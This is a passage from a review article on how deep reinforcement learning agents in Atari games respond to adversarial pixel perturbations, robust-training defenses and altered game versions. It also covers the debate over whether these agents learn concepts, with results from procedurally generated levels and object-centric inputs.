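| CAR-DQN | 21 → 21 | 33.3 → 33.2 | 1,356 → 1,357 | 49,500 → 48,230 |

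At this budget, the defenses work. SA-DQN loses about a tenth of its ordinary score in Freeway and 7% in Bank Heist. RADIAL and CAR-DQN lose almost nothing, which fits Li and colleagues' claim that robustness and ordinary skill don't have to conflict. The main drawback is training time. In Li and colleagues' experiments, each defense started from a plain DQN that had already trained for 6 million steps and added 4.5 million more. This took about 27 hours for SA-DQN, 14 for CAR-DQN and 12 for RADIAL on the same hardware.

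The test is narrow, however. Studies of these defenses have mostly used the same four games, and Li and colleagues gave the network one image at a time instead of four. The attacker could therefore change only 7,056 inputs instead of 28,224, which was still enough to ruin plain DQN.

The defenses differ more when the attacker exceeds the budget used in training. Oikarinen and colleagues trained their robust agents with a budget of 1/255 and then attacked them with up to five times as much. These are the Road Runner scores:

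| Agent | No attack | ε = 1/255 | ε = 3/255 | ε = 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain A3C | 34,420 | 31,040 | 3,025 | 350 |
| SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |
| RADIAL-A3C | 34,825 | 31,960 | 29,920 | 31,545 |

In Pong, SA-DQN went from a perfect score at 3/255 to −19.75 at 5/255, while RADIAL-DQN kept its perfect score.

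Without any defense, A3C withstood the weakest attack in Pong, Bank Heist and Road Runner. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that its network's max-pooling layers helped, because they pass on only the highest output in each small patch and so absorb many small changes. They suggest that making more random moves during training also helped. If the max-pooling layers did help, some of the differences that earlier studies found between DQN and A3C may come from the shape of the network rather than how the agent learns.

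### Attackers that plan ahead

PGD is designed to change the agent's current move and ignores what happens next. Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, write that Zhang and colleagues' 2020 defenses were not robust enough against stronger attacks because their training didn't include an attacker that estimates long-term reward. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) proposed alternately training the agent and an attacker that learns, but this takes about twice as much play. Nakanishi and colleagues avoid the extra play by deriving the attacker's values from the agent's own, since the two have opposite goals. They designed their method for continuous-control tasks.

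They also distinguish fragility that comes from a network whose outputs change too abruptly from fragility that comes from risk in the task itself. They illustrate the second with a valley that has two bridges, a short narrow one and a longer wide one. The short bridge is the better choice in clear weather, but the wide one may be better in heavy fog. Smoothing the network wouldn't teach an agent to take the wide bridge in fog.

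The fog example seems to contradict Li and colleagues mostly because it involves a larger perturbation. A change of one brightness level in Pong hides almost nothing, whereas thick fog can hide whether the agent is at the middle of the narrow bridge or at its edge. The agent should steer differently in those two positions, so the consistency assumption fails in the fog.

In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025), Li and colleagues built the consistency condition into the definition of the decision process. They also extended the largest-error argument to PPO, where it means controlling the largest change in the action probabilities. They report that the resulting agents did better than earlier ones in Atari games and simulated robot tasks.

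*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, from 2026, returns to training under attack and adjusts the attack's strength to the situation. The attack must leave a fraction α of the reward at stake within reach:

reachable reward ≥ worst case + α × (normal reward − worst case)

If an agent could normally expect 20 points and the strongest attack would reduce this to −20, an α of 0.3 means the agent must still be able to reach −8. This allows strong attacks when the agent has time to recover, but only weak ones when a single mistake would be final. Agents trained with intermediate values of α withstood a wider range of attack strengths than agents trained with a fixed strength, and kept their ordinary performance.

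### Brightness, blur and rotation

These defenses all protect against small changes to individual inputs. In *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, Korkmaz (2023) tested whether they also help with changes that no attacker has to compute, such as brightening, blurring or slightly rotating the picture. Korkmaz tested a plain Double DQN and versions trained with either SA-DQN's penalty or RADIAL.

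The table shows the impact of each change, measured much as in Korkmaz's study of shared perturbations, except that an impact of 1 here means the score fell to the game's minimum.

| Change | Bank Heist: plain | SA-DQN | RADIAL | Pong: plain | SA-DQN | RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compression artifacts | 0.98 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
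| Change of perspective | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Blur | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Rotation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shift by 1 or 2 pixels | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Nearly every agent's performance collapsed under nearly every change, though the rotations were only 1.4 degrees in Bank Heist and 3 degrees in Pong. The one clear exception was a robustly trained agent, SA-DQN, which blur did not affect in Bank Heist.

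Korkmaz nevertheless concludes that robust training makes agents more fragile than plain training does. This conclusion rests on a second experiment, which varied the strength of the changes. When the picture was brightened by 3.1 to 20 units, apparently on a 0–255 scale, the robustly trained agent's performance collapsed while the plain agent's barely dropped. The first experiment couldn't have revealed this difference because its changes were strong enough to ruin the plain agent's performance too.

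The brightness result is hard to reconcile with the PGD scores. Brightening every pixel by 3.1 levels only slightly exceeds the change allowed by an attack budget of 3/255. Under PGD attacks with that budget, SA-DQN kept 98% of its score in Bank Heist and all of it in Pong. Either PGD failed to find a simple and damaging change, or the agents in the two studies differed in some important way.

Korkmaz's explanation is that computed perturbations mostly add fine detail to a picture, while a change in brightness affects it broadly, so training against computed perturbations leaves the agent exposed to brightness changes. This explanation is incomplete for defenses that use certified bounds, because those bounds cover every change within the budget, broad or fine. These defenses offer no protection against changes that exceed the budget, but that alone doesn't explain why a robustly trained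 agent would do worse than one trained without a defense.

### Why one remedy doesn't cover both failures

These results suggest that fragility to pixel perturbations and failure on altered games are separate defects. The most direct evidence comes from shifting the picture. Everything on the screen moves together, so the ball and paddle keep their relative positions, yet agents that could withstand computed perturbations failed as completely as ordinary ones.

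The sizes of the changes help explain this. The defenses trained agents to resist a change of one brightness level, but repainting Breakout's paddle from muted red to pure red lowers its brightness by about 34 levels, and moving an object changes the pixels at its edges by its full contrast with the background. Raising that limit to cover such differences wouldn't work either. If the limit were half the ball's brightness, an attacker could turn the ball and the black background the same gray, and the agent, like the player in the three-room game, couldn't tell apart situations that call for different moves. To cope with a recolored or moved paddle, an agent has to ignore some large changes and respond correctly to others, and a limit on pixel values can't distinguish between them.

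Outside Atari, Oikarinen and colleagues also trained PPO agents with and without RADIAL on 200 levels of CoinRun and tested them on new levels. Without an attack, the two agents scored almost the same, 6.66 with RADIAL and 6.65 without. Under PGD with a budget of 5/255, the agent with RADIAL scored 6.67 and the one without scored 3.36. RADIAL had removed the weakness to perturbations but didn't change how well the agent handled new levels. The pattern was the same in another game, Fruitbot, but in a third, Jumper, RADIAL slightly lowered the score on new levels. Oikarinen and colleagues caution that their method doesn't address changes in the environment.

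The two weaknesses may still share a cause, because one of the methods that helped DQN in some unfamiliar game modes also discourages abrupt changes in its outputs. That method is a weight penalty, which was used together with dropout.

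## What the failures show about memorized and conceptual skill

Cognitive scientists predicted some of these failures before anyone had measured them. In *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People*, Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) wrote that changing the color or appearance of objects would have "devastating consequences" for a trained DQN. They inferred this from how differently DQN and people learn, and had not tested it. Two years later, the psychologist Gary Marcus used the first altered-game tests to argue that these agents don't have concepts such as "ball" or "wall".

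### The case that agents lack concepts

Lake and colleagues describe having a concept as having a model of a kind of thing and being able to apply it flexibly in new ways. In their main Atari example, Frostbite, the 2015 DQN trained for about 924 hours of game time and reached less than 10% of the score of a professional tester who had practiced for about two hours. Two of the researchers watched two minutes of expert play on video and matched or beat the tester's average within 20 minutes of practice. Lake and colleagues suggest that people work out what the objects do and what the goal is, then use that knowledge to plan, whereas DQN slowly learns which moves to make on which screens.

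DQN's low score is out of date. Variants of DQN had already reached 96% of the tester's level when Lake and colleagues wrote, and the DQN in the HackAtari tests beat the tester's average. Lake and colleagues' prediction about inflexibility has held up better, since the same DQN lost nearly all its points when the ice blocks stood still in a line.

Lake and colleagues also list new goals that a person could adopt immediately in Frostbite, such as getting the lowest possible score, catching as many fish as possible, or beating a friend by only a little. DQN can't pursue a new goal without retraining, because its Q-values estimate one kind of reward and its input has no way to specify a different goal. This limitation follows from the design and doesn't show whether the network can recognize a fish.

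A popular video of DQN playing Breakout has a caption saying that the system "realizes" that digging a tunnel is the best way to win. Marcus (2018) objects in *Deep Learning* that the system has no idea what a tunnel or a wall is, and has learned only what to do in particular situations. He compares the caption to overattribution, animal psychologists' term for crediting an animal with more understanding than its behavior requires.

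His evidence at the time was thin: Vicarious' tests with a raised paddle and an added wall, the pixel perturbations of Huang and colleagues, and a remark, without figures, that his own company had found similar failures in a slalom game. Vicarious had tested a briefly trained A3C, not the DQN in the video. Later tests on fully trained agents support him much better, but they don't show that the agents learned nothing general. Gamrian and Goldberg's A3C played altered Breakout well once a translator had made the images look like the original game, and Farebrother and colleagues' DQN coped fairly well with nearly invisible bricks.

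Part of the disagreement is about what it takes to have a concept. If having the concept of a paddle requires using one correctly wherever it is and whatever it looks like, a DQN that fails when the paddle is red doesn't have the concept. But an agent can meet this standard for some changes and not others, so a single test is a poor way to decide whether it has the concept.

### What people bring to a game

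A common reply to Lake and Marcus is that the comparison with people is unfair. Training on one fixed game doesn't reward an agent for handling changes that never occur in it, such as a different paddle color or row. People have seen objects change color and position all their lives.

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues measured how much this earlier knowledge helps. They designed a small game in which the player climbs ladders and avoids enemies to fetch a key and reach a door. They redrew it in ways that hid information from people but left the rules and the shortest route unchanged. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

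| What the redrawn game hides | Average time to finish (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original game) | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| What each object is (plain colored blocks) | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| What each object is (misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Which blocks are objects at all | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Where one can walk and climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| The same, with every platform and ladder looking different | 7.6 | 14.8 |
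| All of this information | 20 | 40 |

In the last version, people moved almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorizing the game. So many gave up that the researchers had to raise the pay, which means the average of 20 minutes probably understates the difficulty.

To check that the redrawn games weren't simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent from scratch on versions of a smaller game. Hiding what the objects were, which blocks were objects, or where the player could walk made no significant difference to the agent, which had no earlier knowledge to lose. Only making things that behaved alike look different slowed it down, and it then took about twice as long to learn. This may be because a convolutional filter responds in the same way to the same pattern anywhere on the screen.

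Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, the players saw a princess, assumed reaching her was the goal, and missed rewards hidden elsewhere. An agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

This study supports the claim that people bring prior knowledge to a new game, but it doesn't test for the kind of failure seen in DQN. No participant learned the original game and then switched to a redrawn one, so the results can't show how well a person's trained skill carries over to a changed game. They do suggest that the beginners in the HackAtari study owed much of their success on altered games to knowledge they had before the study.

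A reviewer told Lake and colleagues that people and DQN are solving different tasks, because people come to each game with years of related experience. The researchers accepted this as another way of putting their own point, since a machine meant to learn like a person has to face the tasks that people face. Both sides can therefore agree that DQN lacks something people have, but still disagree about whether the same kind of network would acquire it from more varied training or would need a different design.

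### Four explanations that predict different failures

To say that an agent has "memorized" a game can mean several things, and each predicts its own pattern of failures.

| Explanation | What should hurt the agent | What shouldn't | What should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| It repeats a fixed sequence of moves | a delayed move, a new starting position | new colors, perturbed pixels | random delays during training |
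| It relies on a shortcut | separating the cue from what the cue predicts | any change that leaves the cue reliable | training games in which the cue misleads |
| Its features are tied to exact appearance | new colors, backgrounds or screen positions | new rules, as long as the screens look familiar | more varied pictures, or translation back to the old ones |
| It has no concept of objects | familiar objects in new arrangements or roles | small variations on situations it has met | objects and their positions as input |

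An agent can have more than one of these faults. The failures on translated screens in Breakout suggest that the agent relies on exact appearance, and the failures against a frozen opponent in Pong suggest that it relies on a shortcut. A lack of object concepts is the hardest fault to test for, because an agent without them would have to rely on shortcuts or exact appearance anyway. The best test available is to supply the agent with the objects and see whether it still fails.

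### What random delays rule out

Sticky actions, which Machado and colleagues designed to expose agents that repeat a fixed sequence, delay a new move with probability 0.25. Suppose a memorized sequence works only if the agent changes buttons 20 times at exactly the right moments. The chance that all 20 changes take effect on time is

0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003

or about one in 300. An agent that watches the screen has much less trouble. The average delay is only a third of a step, and the agent can correct for it when it sees where the paddle has ended up.

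DQN's scores barely changed with sticky actions, while those of the Brute, which repeats a fixed sequence of actions, fell sharply. But DQN was trained separately with and without sticky actions, so its scores show that it can learn to play about as well when a fixed sequence won't work, not that a DQN trained without sticky actions would play as well with them. *Dopamine* (2018), which introduced a software framework for such experiments, reports that sticky actions typically lower the scores of both DQN and Rainbow, though Rainbow still scores higher.

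The agents in the large HackAtari study had trained with sticky actions and still failed on recolored and simplified games, so fixed sequences of actions can't explain those failures. The other three explanations remain possible because sticky actions change the timing of events but not how objects look or relate to each other. The opponent's paddle in Pong still follows the ball, and Breakout's paddle still has the same brightness on every screen.

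An agent can also memorize a route by learning which way to turn at particular screens, without memorizing a list of moves. Witty and colleagues' Amidar agent seems to have done this. If sticky actions delay a turn by a step or two, those screens change very little, so the agent could still follow the route. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, call sticky actions a superficial remedy because the agent keeps meeting nearly identical states.

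### Training on many versions

One proposed remedy is Procgen, a set of 16 games that grew out of CoinRun. A program generates each level, varying the layout, the graphics and where objects appear. If agents fail on altered games because their training never varied, agents that train on enough Procgen levels should do well on new ones.

Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on new levels. With small sets, the agents overfitted strongly in almost every game. They needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap between their scores on training levels and new ones. In many games, training on more levels also raised their scores on the training levels themselves.

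Another experiment imitated how Atari agents train. Every episode followed the same sequence of levels and ended as soon as the agent failed. The agents became competent on the first several levels in most of the games. When the levels came in random order, the agents' scores showed that they had learned "almost nothing" about the levels in general.

This supports the reply to Lake and Marcus, but the comparison with Atari is loose. A new Procgen level can differ from the old ones in both layout and graphics, a much bigger change than a red paddle. The agents were also trained with PPO rather than DQN. The researchers' version of Rainbow, which is closer to DQN, learned far less consistently on Procgen, and they couldn't say why.

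Training on varied levels is not enough if the network is too small. DQN's 2015 network almost completely failed to learn when trained on Procgen's varied levels. IMPALA-style networks did better, and they improved further, on both training and new levels, when researchers gave each layer two or four times as many filters. A standard DQN might therefore not have learned a more general skill even if its designers had varied the games.

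Taiga, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Multi-Task Pretraining and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, found much the same on Atari. They trained IMPALA on several of a game's built-in modes and difficulties, then tested it on the remaining ones. Given the same total amount of training data, agents trained on more variants did better on new ones. The advantage could persist even after another 200 million frames of training on the new variant. Here too, training on more variants required a larger network.

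A gap between training and test scores often remains. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes significant gaps in all 16 Procgen games with methods such as PPO. Agents in the usual test train on only 200 or 500 levels, though, so the gap partly reflects how little variety they get.

It is also unclear what an agent has learned when the gap closes. Marcus distinguishes interpolation, which fills in between known examples, from extrapolation, which goes beyond them. New Procgen levels come from the same generator as the training levels, so success on them could be interpolation. An agent trained with paddles of many colors at many heights might handle any paddle in that range and still fail when the ball bounces differently.

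### Giving the agent objects

If agents fail because they lack the concept of an object, giving them the objects should help. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* with a method called OCCAM. A program finds the objects on each screen and blacks out everything else, and a PPO agent learns from the result. The object mask keeps each object's appearance, the binary mask turns every object into a white rectangle, the class mask gives each type of object its own shade, and "planes" puts each type in a separate image. The researchers also trained agents on a list of the objects' properties, without any image.

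They tested all of these agents on Pong with the freezing opponent and the invisible one.

| Input | Ordinary Pong | Opponent freezes | Opponent invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 21 | −4 | not reported |
| Object mask | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Binary mask | 21 | 11 | 21 |
| Class mask | 21 | 8 | 21 |
| Planes | 21 | 12 | 21 |
| List of objects | 21 | −21 | −21 |

The agent given a list of objects did worst, although the list included the ball's exact position. It didn't have to use that position, because the opponent's height on the screen predicted the right move just as well in training. So an agent can learn a shortcut even when its input identifies the objects.

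The good results with masks are harder to explain. Blüml and colleagues suggest that masks and convolutional filters together favor the ball, because the ball is close to the agent's paddle when the two meet. But the pixel agent has the same kind of filters, and Pong's background is so plain that a mask removes little.

Masks protect agents well against new colors, as expected when the mask removes those colors. They help much less when the rules change. In Freeway, changes to how cars move still caused large losses. In Linear River, a variant of River Raid, the pixel agent scored 6,689, not far below its 7,849 on the original game, while the agents with masks fell from about 8,000 to between 2,705 and 2,932. The masks hide the river, so these agents may have learned its course from the objects along it, which would mislead them once the course changed.

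Agents may also memorize the maze in Ms. Pac-Man. The object masks hide the maze's walls, yet the agents with masks scored 5,880, compared with 3,174 for the pixel agent. Every game starts in the same maze, so an agent could learn from experience where the walls are and do well without seeing them. This is what we would expect if the reply to Lake and Marcus is right, because training doesn't reward an agent for looking at walls that don't move.

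SCoBots, the readable agents that revealed the Pong shortcut, have more structure built in because their input includes relations between objects. In the HackAtari tests, they lost less than 30% of their performance on 9 of the 15 games. They did better than the pixel agents, but their losses were larger on the other six games.

### Positions relative to the player

An object's position can mean its place on the screen or its place relative to something else. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* compares the two. Suppose that in Asterix the player is in row 1, column 0, and a cauldron worth points is in row 1, column 5. Later the player is in row 3, column 4, and a cauldron is in row 3, column 9. The screen positions are all different, but subtracting the player's position gives the same result both times:

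(1, 5) − (1, 0) = (0, 5)

(3, 9) − (3, 4) = (0, 5)

An agent given relative positions has to learn only once that a cauldron five columns to its right is worth running to, while an agent given screen positions has to learn this again for each row and column it could be in.

The researchers trained five agents of each kind on 13 games for 40 million frames and tested them on altered versions. One test shifted the whole picture into the empty border around it, so nothing was lost and every object kept its place relative to the others. The two object-based agents in the table use the same transformer network and differ only in how they receive positions.

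| Game and change | Pixels | Objects, screen positions | Objects, relative positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien, picture shifted | 1,644 → 277 | 474 → 242 | 1,511 → 1,686 |
| Breakout, picture shifted | 205 → 9 | 323 → 98 | 330 → 309 |
| Pong, picture shifted | 17 → −19 | 18 → −15 | 13 → 14 |
| Pong, opponent invisible | 17 → 17 | 18 → −20 | 13 → 14 |
| Freeway, cars stopped | 32 → 32 | 31 → 8 | 32 → 32 |
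| Ms. Pac-Man, different level | 3,907 → 466 | 217 → 413 | 2,449 → 214 |

Overall, the pixel agents' performance fell by 88% after the shift. The distance between the paddle and the ball didn't change, so a policy that used it to place the paddle would have played just as well. The pixel agents' skill therefore depended heavily on where things were on the screen. The agents with relative positions lost almost no performance, but they could not have failed this test, because subtracting the player's position cancels any shift. The researchers had built this part of the concept into the input, so the agents didn't need to learn it.

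The choice of reference point matters too, and it required a person to know which object was important. In a simple game of tag that the researchers made, agents caught the target about 22 times per episode when positions were given relative to the player, 1.4 times when they were relative to a fixed landmark, and 0.7 times when they were relative to an irrelevant moving object.

The Pong and Freeway results count against the claim that pixel agents always learn shortcuts. The pixel agents here played as well against an invisible opponent as against a visible one, whereas Delfosse and colleagues' agents did about as badly as random play. The new agents trained for twice as long, but nobody has tested whether that explains the difference. It is also unclear why relative positions protected the object-based agents, since the opponent's height relative to the player would have worked equally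 well as a shortcut.

Across the ten HackAtari variants in the study, the pixel agents lost only 7% of their points, compared with 4% for the transformer with relative positions and 30% for the one with screen positions. The 7% understates their losses because it is an interquartile mean, which leaves out the worst quarter of the results. The pixel agents lost more than 80% of their points in both Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite. Still, the result shows how much conclusions about pixel agents depend on which variants researchers choose.

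Another test changed only the order of the objects in the agent's list. The transformer ignores order by design, but the Pong score of a simpler network with relative positions fell from 18 to −21. That network had learned what to do with the numbers in each place on the list, so it could not recognize the ball when its numbers moved to a different place. An agent that receives objects can therefore be as rigid as one that receives pixels, though in a different respect.

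### Whether pixel perturbations bear on concepts

Marcus also cites the perturbations of Huang and colleagues as evidence that DQN's solutions are superficial. This is weaker evidence than the failures on altered games, because similar perturbations also fool accurate image classifiers. *Recent Advances in Deep Learning* (2018), a survey of the field, lists the ease of fooling image-recognition networks among the general limitations of deep learning. Yet these networks classify new photographs well, which is the kind of transfer that critics say DQN lacks.

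Classifiers may lack concepts too, and Marcus does think that deep learning's patterns are often more superficial than they first appear. If so, the perturbations are evidence about neural networks in general. They can't show whether DQN learned less about paddles than another network would have, or whether training on a single game caused the failure. The CoinRun agents trained with RADIAL also suggest that perturbations are limited evidence of what an agent has learned, since removing the agents' sensitivity to them did not improve play on new levels.

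The perturbations are evidence against one of the four explanations, that DQN plays a fixed sequence of moves. When a perturbation makes DQN lose every point in Pong, DQN must have been using the screen, even if it trained without sticky actions.

### Language models as players

Language models could provide a different test of the reply about prior knowledge. Their training text describes balls, paddles and Atari games, so unlike DQN, they start with some knowledge of these things. If people cope with a frozen opponent or a red paddle because they have prior knowledge, a language model might cope too.

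Recent benchmarks bear on this question but don't answer it. *TextAtari* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) turns Atari screens into written descriptions and tests language agents on tasks of up to 100,000 steps. *GVGAI-LLM* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a game description language to create new arcade-style games and levels quickly, so that models can't rely on having seen them before. In *Lmgame-Bench*, Hu et al. (2026) tested 13 models on video games and found weaknesses in reading the game state from the screen and in reasoning about space and time. A model that misreads the screen may play badly even if it has learned what a paddle is for.

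None of these benchmarks is designed to compare how a model plays an ordinary Atari game with how it plays an altered one. PoE-World makes that comparison, but it played both versions of Pong poorly, and its language model writes rules that predict the game rather than choosing the moves itself.
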